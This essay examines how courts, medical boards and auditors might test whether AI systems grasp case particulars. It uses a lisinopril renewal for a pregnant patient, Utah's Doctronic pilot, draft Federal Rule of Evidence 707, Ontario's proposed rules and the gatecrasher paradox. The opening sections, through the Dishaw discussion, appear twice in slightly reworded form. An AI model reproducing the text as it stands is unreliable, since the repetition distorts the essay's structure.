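# How courts, medical boards and auditors could test whether an AI system understands a particular case

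## What does it mean to grasp the particulars of a case?

To grasp a case is to take in the facts that bear on the right decision and let them shape the decision. Courts, medical boards and auditors have long had to judge whether people can do this. A judge asks whether an expert's opinion fits this accident or only accidents in general. A medical board licenses doctors who will meet patients unlike any in the textbook, and an auditor wants to know whether a junior colleague has read the contract. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same work, so these institutions face the same question about machines. Their tools for answering it are mostly old, such as hearings, examinations, supervised practice, file review and questioning.

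### A request to renew lisinopril

Suppose a patient writes to renew her lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. She gives her dose, says she feels well, asks for a 90-day supply and names her preferred pharmacy. Near the end she adds that she is nine weeks pregnant. The rest of the request is routine, but her pregnancy makes the usual renewal wrong.

The reason is in the boxed warning on the drug's US label. RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), a repackager's version of that label, instructs prescribers to stop the drug as soon as possible after learning of a pregnancy. In the second and third trimesters, drugs of this type reduce the fetus's kidney function and raise the risk of illness and death before and after birth. MotherToBaby's *Lisinopril* (2026), a fact sheet from a non-profit information service, says nobody knows whether taking the drug in the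 first trimester makes birth defects more likely. The sheet also urges patients to talk to their healthcare providers before changing how they take the drug, because untreated illness has its own risks in pregnancy.

At nine weeks, most of the danger is still to come, and a 90-day supply would last until about week 22, well into the second trimester. The system should hold the routine renewal and quickly get her to a clinician, who can stop the lisinopril and choose another treatment for her blood pressure. A system that noticed the pregnancy but only refused the request and closed the chat would still have handled the case badly.

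The pregnancy is one of the *case particulars*, the facts of this one case, rather than the general rule, that bear on what to decide in it. It is also a *material fact*, meaning that if it were different, the decision should be different too. Her choice of pharmacy is an *immaterial fact*, because whether to renew should not depend on which one she names. But a fact is material only to a particular decision, and the pharmacy does matter when deciding where to send the tablets. The same fact can also count against one request and in favor of another. If this patient had asked for folic acid, which doctors commonly recommend in pregnancy, her being nine weeks pregnant would have been a reason to say yes.

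Some facts matter only when they occur together. The lisinopril label rules out combining the drug with aliskiren, another blood-pressure medicine, in patients who have diabetes. Neither diabetes nor aliskiren alone triggers that prohibition, so a reader who checks each fact separately against a list will miss it.

A doctor can know a drug's pregnancy warning by heart and still renew a prescription because she missed the line in the patient's notes that made the warning relevant. Philosophers have long distinguished knowing a rule from seeing that it applies to a particular case. Immanuel Kant defined the power of judgment as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*. He thought that no further rule could do this job, because someone would have to judge when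 to apply that rule too. If he is right, longer instructions can't guarantee good decisions, whether by a doctor or a machine.

### Testing by what someone does

An *operational test* determines whether a person or system has an ability by observing what they do under stated conditions. A driving test is one example. For lisinopril, an examiner could send the patient's message through the channel real patients use and check whether the routine renewal goes out. The examiner must set the passing criteria beforehand, or almost any result will look like success afterwards. A medical board has to decide about each applicant, even though some philosophers hold that no behaviour could prove understanding.

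Such a test can credit the system with an ability it lacks (a *false pass*) or miss one it has (a *false fail*). In a false pass, the system might hold the renewal because the photograph of the pill bottle was blurred, or because a crude filter stops every message containing the word "pregnant", even one from a man whose sister is expecting. In a false fail, the web form may have cut off the last line of the message, so that the system never received the fact it supposedly missed, or the system may have alerted a doctor by a route the examiner was not watching. A paired-case test rules out some of these explanations by comparing two versions of the request that differ only in the pregnancy line.

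Utah has tried something close to this on real patients. In January 2026 the state announced the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), which includes the company's own proposal, the system may renew drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list of eligible drugs includes lisinopril (number 114). For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

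That review is a serious operational test, since it uses real requests and catches errors before they reach anyone. But the proposal's section on case review makes the rate of agreement between physician and system a benchmark without setting a passing figure. High agreement over 250 patients would also show little about the woman in the example unless some of them resembled her. Before deciding, the system works through eight checks, including the dose, side effects, drug interactions and allergies. None mentions pregnancy by name. One asks about new medical events, and a patient might well mention a pregnancy there, but a test should check whether she would.

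The two errors have different consequences. A false pass here could expose a fetus to a harmful drug. The harm from a false fail is easier to overlook. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and patients who cannot get a renewal may go without their medication. An institution that worries only about false passes will reject some systems that would have helped.

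### Understanding as a set of abilities

"Understanding" is too vague to test for, so a test needs more specific abilities to look for. The philosopher Alison Hills identifies several. On her view, people who understand why something is so have the connection between the fact and its reason under their control. They can follow someone else's explanation and give their own. They can also draw the conclusion when given the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

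An examiner can ask for each of these. A doctor who understands why the lisinopril renewal is wrong can follow a colleague's account of the damage to fetal kidneys and explain it to the patient in ordinary words. The doctor can also conclude that the routine renewal should stop when told only that a patient on lisinopril is pregnant. If the next pregnant patient takes enalapril, another drug from the same family, the doctor should reach the same conclusion without a fresh warning, but should not reach it for folic acid. This similar case is the most telling test, because someone who has memorised one sentence about lisinopril can recite the explanation and still miss the problem with enalapril.

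Other philosophers dispute the account. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's conception is too narrow, in part because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. Sliwa proposes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Philosophers have also long debated whether Hills's abilities distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge at all. Morita, reviewing that debate, discusses Sullivan's claim that people already need those abilities to know things. The debate matters little to a medical board, which wants to see the abilities even if Sullivan is right that they belong to knowledge as well.

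*The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw 2024) raises an objection that matters more in practice. Hills's account concerns understanding *why* something is so, but Dishaw points out that a person can have that and still not understand how a fact bears on what to do. In one example, Xavier, a photojournalist about to leave for a dangerous region, has to decide whether to tell his family where he is going. He understands why it is usually wrong to cause people anxiety, but his family's worry carries no weight in his decision, perhaps because he is so excited about the trip that he hasn't thought of it. His colleague Anna faces the same choice and weighs both her parents' fear and the wrong of lying to them, but reaches what Dishaw stipulates is the wrong answer.

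Dishaw is writing about morality, so applying this to prescriptions is an analogy, though I think most clinicians would recognise both characters.

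## What does it mean to grasp the particulars of a case?

Grasping a case means taking in the facts that bear on the right decision and letting them shape that decision. Courts, medical boards and auditors have long had to judge whether people can do this. A judge asks whether an expert's opinion fits the accident in dispute or only accidents in general. A medical board licenses doctors who will meet patients unlike any in the textbook, and an auditor wants to know whether a junior colleague read the contract. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same work, so these institutions must ask the same question about them. Their tools for answering it are mostly old, such as hearings, examinations, supervised practice, file review and questioning.

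### A request to renew lisinopril

A patient writes to renew her lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. She gives her dose, says she feels well, asks for a 90-day supply and names a pharmacy. Near the end, she adds that she is nine weeks pregnant. The request would otherwise be routine, but her pregnancy makes the usual renewal wrong.

The drug's US label gives the reason. The version in *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), from the repackaging company RemedyRepack, opens with a boxed warning that prescribers should stop the drug as soon as possible after learning of a pregnancy. In the second and third trimesters, drugs of this type reduce the fetus's kidney function and raise the risk of illness and death before and after birth. But according to MotherToBaby's *Lisinopril* (2026), a fact sheet from a non-profit information service, nobody knows whether taking lisinopril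 in the first trimester makes birth defects more likely. The service urges patients to talk to their healthcare providers before changing how they take the drug, because untreated illness also carries risks in pregnancy.

At nine weeks, most of the known danger is still ahead of her, but a 90-day supply would last until about week 22, well into the second trimester. The system should hold the routine renewal and quickly get her to a clinician, who can stop the lisinopril and choose another treatment for her blood pressure. A system that noticed the pregnancy but only refused the request and closed the chat would still have handled the case badly.

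The pregnancy is one of the *case particulars*, the facts of this case that bear on the decision, as opposed to the general rule. It is also a *material fact*, meaning that if it were different, the decision should be different. Her choice of pharmacy is an *immaterial fact* when deciding whether to renew, because the answer should be the same whichever pharmacy she names. It is material when deciding where to send the tablets. Whether a fact is material therefore depends on the decision, and the same fact can count against one request and in favor of another. If this patient had asked for folic acid, which doctors commonly recommend in pregnancy, the same fact would have been a reason to say yes.

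Some facts matter only in combination. The lisinopril label rules out combining the drug with aliskiren, another blood-pressure medicine, in patients who have diabetes. Neither diabetes nor aliskiren alone triggers that prohibition, so a reader who checks each fact separately against a list will miss it.

A doctor can know that a drug carries a pregnancy warning and still renew a pregnant patient's prescription because she missed the line that mentioned the pregnancy. Philosophers have long distinguished knowing a rule from seeing that it applies to a particular case. Immanuel Kant defined the power of judgment as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* uses. He also thought that no further rule could replace this capacity, since someone would then have to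 judge when to apply the further rule. If he is right, writing longer instructions for a doctor or a machine cannot guarantee good decisions.

### Testing by what someone does

An *operational test* determines whether a person or system has an ability by what they do under stated conditions. A driving test is one example. In the lisinopril case, an examiner could send the patient's message through the same channel real patients use and check whether the routine renewal goes out. The examiner has to decide in advance what counts as passing, or almost any result will look like success. A medical board has to decide about an applicant even if, as some philosophers hold, no behaviour could prove understanding.

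Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A *false pass* credits the system with an ability it lacks. For example, the system might hold the renewal because the photograph of the pill bottle was blurry, or because a crude filter stops every message containing the word "pregnant", including one from a man whose sister is expecting. A *false fail* misses an ability the system has. The web form may have cut off the last line of the message, so that the system never received the fact it supposedly missed, or the system may have alerted a doctor by a route the examiner was not watching. A paired-case test, which compares two versions of the request that differ only in the pregnancy line, rules out some of these explanations.

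Utah has tried something close to this on real patients. In January 2026, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system take part legally in decisions to renew prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which includes the company's proposal, sets out the terms. The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and lisinopril is number 114 on the list of eligible drugs. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

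That review is a serious operational test, since it uses real requests and can catch errors before they reach anyone. But the proposal's section on case review makes the rate of agreement between physician and system a benchmark without setting a passing rate. High agreement over 250 patients would also show little about the woman in the example unless some of them resembled her. Before deciding, the system works through eight checks, including dose, side effects, drug interactions and allergies. None mentions pregnancy by name. One covers new medical events, and a patient might well bring up her pregnancy there, but a test should find out whether she would.

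The two errors are not equally harmful. A false pass here could expose a fetus to a harmful drug. The harm from a false fail is easier to overlook. Doctronic reports in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients who cannot get a renewal may go without their medication. An institution that considers only false passes will reject some systems that would have helped.

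### Understanding as a set of abilities

"Understanding" is too vague to test, but the philosopher Alison Hills has offered a more definite account based on abilities. On her view, people who understand why something is so have control over the connection between the fact and its reason. They can follow someone else's explanation and give their own. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

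An examiner can ask for each of these. A doctor who understands why the lisinopril renewal is wrong can follow a colleague's account of the damage to fetal kidneys and explain it to the patient in ordinary words. If told only that a patient on lisinopril is pregnant, the doctor concludes that the routine renewal should stop. The similar case is the most telling, because someone who has memorised one sentence about lisinopril can recite the explanation perfectly and still fail to apply it to a related drug. If the next pregnant patient takes enalapril, which is from the same family, the doctor should reach the same conclusion without a fresh warning, and should not reach it for folic acid.

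Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. Sliwa proposes instead that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Philosophers have also long debated whether Hills's abilities distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge. Morita's review of that debate discusses Sullivan's claim that people already need those abilities in order to know things. The debate matters little to a medical board, which would still want to see the abilities if Sullivan is right and they belong to knowledge as well.

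*The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) raises a more practical objection to Hills's account, which concerns understanding *why* something is so. Dishaw points out that a person can have that understanding and still not understand how a fact bears on what to do. In one of his examples, Xavier, a photojournalist about to leave for a dangerous region, has to decide whether to tell his family where he is going. Xavier understands why it is usually wrong to cause people anxiety. Yet he gives his family's worry no weight in this decision, perhaps because he is so excited about the trip that it has not crossed his mind. His colleague Anna faces the same choice and weighs both her parents' fear and the wrong of lying to them, but reaches what Dishaw stipulates is the wrong answer.

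Dishaw is writing about morality, but the analogy to prescriptions is close. Xavier would wrongly pass a written exam on the ethics of worrying one's relatives. Anna would wrongly fail if the examiner marked only final answers, because she saw what mattered but weighed it imperfectly. Dishaw adds that people can treat a promise as binding without being able to say why promises bind. Similarly, a nurse might always stop lisinopril in pregnancy without being able to describe what it does to a fetal kidney. She lacks one of Hills's abilities but would still treat this patient correctly, so an examiner has to decide whether the job requires her to explain the fact or only to use it correctly.

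### What the AI system is, and what job it has

Most of these AI systems run on language models. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text. It produces a reply one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model receives the patient's message as text, and any word in it can influence the reply. Testers would need to check, for each system, whether the line about pregnancy does influence the reply, and in the right direction.

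But patients rarely deal with a model alone. Doctronic's proposal describes several AI agents working together, software that reads the label on a pill bottle, and a query to Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. Pharmacists can also send any renewal back to a physician. If a pharmacist spots the pregnancy after the model misses it, the system as a whole has still worked. A test result therefore applies only to the setup the examiner tested, and it does not carry over if the company later replaces the model or removes the pharmacist's check.

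The proof an institution should want also depends on the system's role. In court, an AI system may be a *source of evidence*. Suppose the patient gets her renewal, her baby is born with damaged kidneys, and she sues. One side offers an AI analysis of her records on whether the drug caused the harm. A judge may first have to decide whether to admit the analysis, and the court then decides what happened and who is legally responsible. The system doesn't need to be able to treat patients, but the judge needs grounds to think that its method gives sound answers to questions of this kind and that it worked from her actual doses and dates.

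In Utah the AI system is closer to a practitioner, because its decision sends tablets to a patient. Medical boards decide who is fit to practise and what to do about practitioners who are not. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only once the system was live, and in an April letter it urged the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce noted the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Their central claim was that every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making. Doctronic, however, had argued in its proposal that refills for chronic conditions mostly follow a routine pattern and that clinicians often approve them without contacting the patient.

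Both descriptions can be true of the same requests. Most may well be routine, but someone or something has to look at each one to find out which are not. For a practitioner, then, the proof has to cover the unusual patient and include asking for facts that nobody volunteered. The woman in the example mentioned her pregnancy, but another patient might not think to.

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatement. The auditor might use an AI system as a tool to read ten thousand supply contracts for a pharmacy chain and pick out those with unusual refund terms. Because the auditor still signs the opinion, the proof can be narrower. It must show that the tool found the clauses that matter in this company's documents, and that the auditor can check enough of its work to notice when it did not.

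### Who answers for the error

Institutions also want a person or company to be answerable when things go wrong, and no test of understanding can provide that. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against the company. But the state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI system handled, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or with another provider. The Utah Department of Commerce says a later agreement on psychiatric drugs, with a company called Legion, also waives some licensing enforcement and leaves liability for harm in place.

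The prescriber's name on such a renewal is no evidence that anyone read the patient's message. A doctor who signs without reading is answerable for a case they never grasped. An AI system could stop every dangerous renewal in a trial and still have no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Good test results might reasonably persuade a state to let a company take on more of the work, but the state still has to decide who pays damages, and who can lose the right to practise, when a pregnant patient is given 90 days of lisinopril.

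## What must a court be shown before it relies on a machine's opinion?

If the lisinopril patient's lawsuit over her baby's kidneys reaches a US federal court, the jury will need help from someone who knows what the drug does in pregnancy. The judge first decides whether the jury may hear that person's opinion. The party offering the opinion, the *proponent*, has to persuade the judge that it is reliable enough to admit. The other side can still attack an admitted opinion at trial, and the jury can reject it.

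### How federal judges screen experts

The modern test comes from a lawsuit over another drug that women took in pregnancy. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Lower courts had turned away the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court replaced that single requirement with a broader inquiry and suggested several factors for judges to consider:

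- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Judges don't have to use every factor, and an opinion can fail one and still come in.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires an expert witness to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party offering the testimony must also show that, more likely than not: (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one; (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data; (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts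 of the case.

A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule. The standard was older, but many courts and litigants had been treating the four conditions as matters for the jury to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules. The amendment also reworded condition (d), which had required that the expert "reliably applied" the method. Now the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application, so a court should exclude an opinion that claims more than the method supports, even if the expert carried out every step properly.

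### A sound method and the wrong dates

Condition (d) concerns the particulars of the case. Suppose the patient's lawyer offers an analysis of whether lisinopril caused the kidney damage. The method is to work out when the fetus was exposed and compare that period with the drug's known effects at each stage of pregnancy. The pharmacy gave her 90 tablets at week nine, so the analysis assumes exposure until about week 22 and concludes that the drug probably caused the damage. But her clinic notes, in the same file, record that she stopped taking the tablets at week ten.

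The file contained enough facts, and the method was sound. The mistake was in the analysis, which counted tablets the pharmacy dispensed as tablets the patient swallowed. The answer would have been reasonable if she had finished the bottle, but she took the drug only in the first trimester, before the period when the known kidney damage occurs. A judge should exclude the opinion under (d). Some judges might exclude it under (b) instead, since the four conditions overlap.

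The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), after a tire blew out on a minivan and a passenger died. The family's expert examined the tire by sight and touch and blamed a defect. He reasoned that if a tire showed fewer than two of four signs of overloading or underinflation, a defect had probably caused the tread to separate. This tire was bald in places, had badly repaired punctures and showed some of the four signs, but he dismissed those signs as too slight to count. The Court accepted that experts can learn from looking at and touching tires. The issue was whether this expert could reliably conclude from his inspection why *this* tire had failed, and the Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It also held that judges must screen testimony from engineers and other technical experts as well as scientists.

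In both examples, someone could find the mistake because they could inspect the reasoning. If the lisinopril analysis had been a single sentence blaming the drug, the judge would not have known which dates it used.

### The gap in the current rules

Rule 702 already applies when a doctor testifies to an opinion she reached using an AI system. But a party might offer the system's output without an expert. A paralegal could upload the patient's records, ask what damaged the baby's kidneys and bring the printed answer to court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

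Rule 702 does not clearly cover that witness. Rule 902(13) lets a party use a written certificate to prove that a computer record is authentic. The certificate might show that a certain program produced the paralegal's printout on a certain day, but it would not be evidence that the program's answer was right.

The committee's solution was a new Rule 707. The draft it published for comment in August 2025 would apply the four conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The committee held hearings on January 15 and 29, 2026, and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

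On May 7 the committee considered three redrafts. Members preferred the middle one, which would ordinarily require an expert but allow exceptions. They agreed that the changes were large enough to need a second round of public comment, but decided to wait until technical experts and practising lawyers had examined the draft in the autumn.

That meeting, held in Boston on October 15, opened with a panel on deepfakes, convincing fabrications such as a video of something that never happened, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Deepfakes raise a different problem because they are presented as genuine recordings, while Rule 707 concerns output that everyone knows came from an AI system. The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 since the meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials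 as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rulemaking project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Rule 707 is therefore not yet binding, but it is still the most detailed account from US federal rulemakers of what a court should want to see.

### What the May 2026 draft would require

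The redraft covers artificial intelligence rather than all machines, and it spells out the four conditions instead of referring back to Rule 702. The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily must also provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof, and the committee mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The rule does not cover facts that nobody could reasonably dispute. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, gave the example of distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept without proof.

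A draft note from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists what judges would usually examine, including whether the system's training data represent the population involved in the case. A system that learned about kidney injury mostly from the records of elderly men might be accurate for them but not for newborns.

Another question is whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". This is the closest the draft comes to addressing the particulars of a case, and the answer depends largely on what counts as similar. Suppose a developer tests its system on 2,000 women who took lisinopril in pregnancy, of whom 40 stopped early. The system could get all 40 wrong, be right about everyone else and still have an error rate of only 2 percent. If the patient in the case stopped at week ten, that study counts heavily against the system, but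 it would look excellent to a judge who thought of her only as a woman who took lisinopril in pregnancy. To choose the right comparison, someone must already know that stopping early is a material fact, and the draft note has no method for identifying such facts.

Judges would also consider what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Getting the same answer again would show that the proponent had not asked twenty times and submitted the one helpful answer. It would not show that the answer was correct, because a system that always counts dispensed tablets as swallowed would repeat that mistake. The records may be more useful for checking correctness, because if they show that the system never received the clinic notes, the judge can identify the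 problem without knowing how the system works.

Someone independent of the developer should also have evaluated the system, and the opponent and independent evaluators should have access to it, for instance through a research licence. The opponent should receive information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. Access may matter more than a finished evaluation. An independent laboratory could have tested the system carefully without including anyone who stopped the drug early, and an opponent with a licence can test it on those cases.

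### Systems that nobody can explain

The draft note is less certain about systems whose results nobody can explain. This difficulty is real and affects the language models that a paralegal is most likely to use, but the committee describes its cause loosely, as a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". Developers set up a training process that adjusts a very large number of internal values. Engineers don't choose those values and can't simply read the reason for a result from them.

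The committee writes that in most such cases the judge should find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. To overcome this, the committee says, the proponent may bring an expert to describe how developers trained the system, and may use validation studies to show that the process has a low error rate.

The committee compares these systems with witnesses who testify from experience, such as a detective who interprets drug dealers' slang. Such a witness can't point to a laboratory method, so the official note to an earlier version of Rule 702 requires the witness to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how it applies to the facts. Nobody can give the last of these explanations for an unexplainable system, so the draft would let the proponent offer test results instead.

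There is a good argument for accepting AI systems whose reasoning no one can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had seen it work. A record of correct answers on hard cases can be better evidence than a fluent explanation, since an expert can give a fluent explanation for a bad opinion too. Banning all unexplainable systems would exclude some that are more accurate than the people who would testify instead.

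But a low error rate mainly supports condition (c), that the method is reliable. Condition (d) concerns how somebody applied the method to this patient, and whether an average can justify a finding about one person is a separate dispute. The draft note does not explain how an unexplainable system meets (d). A proponent could still prove which records went in, check the dates and diagnoses in the output against the file, and show that the validation study included enough patients like this one. If the output is a bare conclusion with no such details, the second step is impossible, and a careful judge should then want the validation cases to be very close to the patient's own. This exception could easily become the normal route into court for general-purpose language models, so how similar the judge requires the cases to be may matter more than the presumption against these models.

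Under draft Rule 707, the judge would decide whether the machine's output is reliable and would not have to decide whether the machine understood the patient's case. A breath-alcohol machine can produce reliable evidence, though nobody thinks it understands drunkenness. The draft keeps Rule 702's four conditions on the testimony but omits the requirement that the witness be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education.

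A company could not fairly advertise that a court had found its system understands medicine just because a judge admitted the system's output. Exclusion would be equally weak evidence that the system lacked understanding, since a judge might exclude an excellent analysis because the party offering it gave notice too late.

### Whether an expert should always be required

The three redrafts differed mainly on this point. The first would have required an expert to satisfy the judge that the output was reliable. The second, which members preferred, makes that the usual requirement but allows exceptions. The third would have required an expert both before the judge and at trial, so that the jury would always hear a witness. That would in effect have merged Rule 707 back into Rule 702.

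People who want an expert to testify every time point out that a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program. Some also feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without experts would encourage parties to stop using them. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Today a judge can admit an AI system's analysis through a witness who knows nothing about it. She thinks the new rule would prevent this.

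Other commenters thought an absolute requirement was too strict. They argued that an expert adds little if unbiased tests show that a system is reliable, and that future systems might even be able to validate themselves. Experts are also expensive, which matters most to a party with a good case and little money.

The argument for exceptions is strongest for a narrow tool that does the same job every time, such as a program that measures distances on standard images. For such a tool, the validation studies may cover everything the judge needs to know. The argument is much weaker for a general system that has read a patient's whole medical file, because a judge cannot learn from a validation study whether this patient resembles the ones in it. An expert who has read both the study and the file can tell the judge, but the draft does not guarantee that she will have read them. The expert has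 to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence", and an engineer might do that well without noticing that the patient stopped her tablets at week ten. For a medical opinion, a judge would often need to hear from a doctor too.

Even under the preferred version, the expert might never appear before the jury, because, as Roth noted, "providing" an expert could mean submitting a sworn written statement to the judge. The jury would then see the output with no expert there to be questioned about it. In that case, the committee suggests that the judge consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

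### Too early, or too broad?

The US Department of Justice would prefer not to have Rule 707. Its representative told the committee in May that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet arisen in court, and that trial judges could handle it with their existing powers. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, disagreed. She said defenders were already seeing such evidence and gave the example of Cellebrite, whose tools copy the contents of phones. A straight copy may need no expert, but if someone feeds it into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships between people, the result is an opinion, and she wanted judges to test it as one. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

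If a witness can present an AI tool's conclusions without a hearing on reliability, and the defence lawyer doesn't object, there may be no ruling, so a shortage of court decisions does not settle this. The Department's better argument is that the technology changes quickly. Rules take years to make, and a definition that fits today's systems may not fit those in use when the rule takes effect.

The complaint about breadth was easier to act on. WLF (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. Most commenters agreed that the phrase was too wide, and the redraft replaced it with "artificial intelligence". The new definition, which comes from a federal statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That still covers a good deal of ordinary software. Another part of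 the rule narrows it more, by limiting it to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, which excludes a printed bank balance. The Department remained worried about common forensic tools that combine AI with older technology, and a lawyer might well struggle to say which part of such a tool produced a given result.

Some critics wanted different standards. One called for a rule "custom-made for its purpose" instead of one borrowed from the vocabulary of human experts. A witness quoted this critic in the testimony packet that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules compiled for its January 15 hearing. The committee's reporter objected that the same AI analysis would then have to meet one set of standards if an expert presented it and another if no expert did. A party could choose whichever was easier.

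### Ontario and the wording of the question

The Canadian province of Ontario is preparing rules that place more emphasis on what the user typed. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible, described them to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. A court could require the party offering the evidence to identify the AI system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence of its validity and reliability. The committee has sent its proposal to the province's attorney general, and in early November Lauwers expected revised wording within the month.

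Lauwers says that an AI system asked to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues will give a materially different answer if it is asked to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity instead. In the lisinopril case, "What caused this baby's kidney damage?" and "How did lisinopril cause this baby's kidney damage?" could produce different reports from the same file. The second question assumes that lisinopril caused the damage, which the patient has to prove. The American draft note covers inputs and records in general but does not specifically mention the wording of the question.

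Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and lawyer-client privilege may cover them. So under the Ontario rule, the judge would decide whether the other side could see them. A party that kept its prompts secret would risk having the evidence excluded.

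## Is a good average record enough to judge one person's case?

Under draft Rule 707, a low error rate could help get an AI system's output admitted as evidence even if nobody can explain how the system works. An error rate measures *aggregate reliability*, which is how often a system is right over many cases. But a judge has to decide a single case. *Individual reliability* is how well supported the system's answer is in the case before the decision-maker. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades, using a rodeo as their standard example, about whether a good average can justify a finding about one person.

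### The gatecrasher

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined an event with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. A claimant in a civil case normally wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not, so by that standard the organisers should win. Cohen thought that result manifestly unjust. The same argument would work against every other spectator, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admissions when 499 people had already paid.

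Part of the problem remains even when the margin is wide. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only ten of the thousand spectators bought tickets. The odds against any one spectator are 99 to 1, but a verdict against him based only on those odds still seems wrong, while one based on a video of him climbing the fence would be fine. Psychologists have confirmed that people outside philosophy react this way too. They call it the Wells effect, as the philosopher Lewis Ross notes.

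Courts have ruled on a similar question. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car, and she did not get a clear look at the bus. She sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. As Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the trial court rejected her claim and the state's highest court agreed, saying that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her somewhat but that this was not enough.

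Cohen blamed the mathematical rule that the two sides' probabilities must add up to one, which gives the organisers whatever probability A lacks. He wanted courts to compare the strength of the case each side had made, instead of dividing a fixed amount of merit between them. Courts using this approach would still need an explanation of what the organisers' case is missing.

### What the odds leave out

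Software can have the same defect. Suppose 98 percent of lisinopril requests are routine, and a program approves every request without reading it. The program is right 98 percent of the time, but its approval of the pregnant patient's request is no evidence that the renewal is safe for her.

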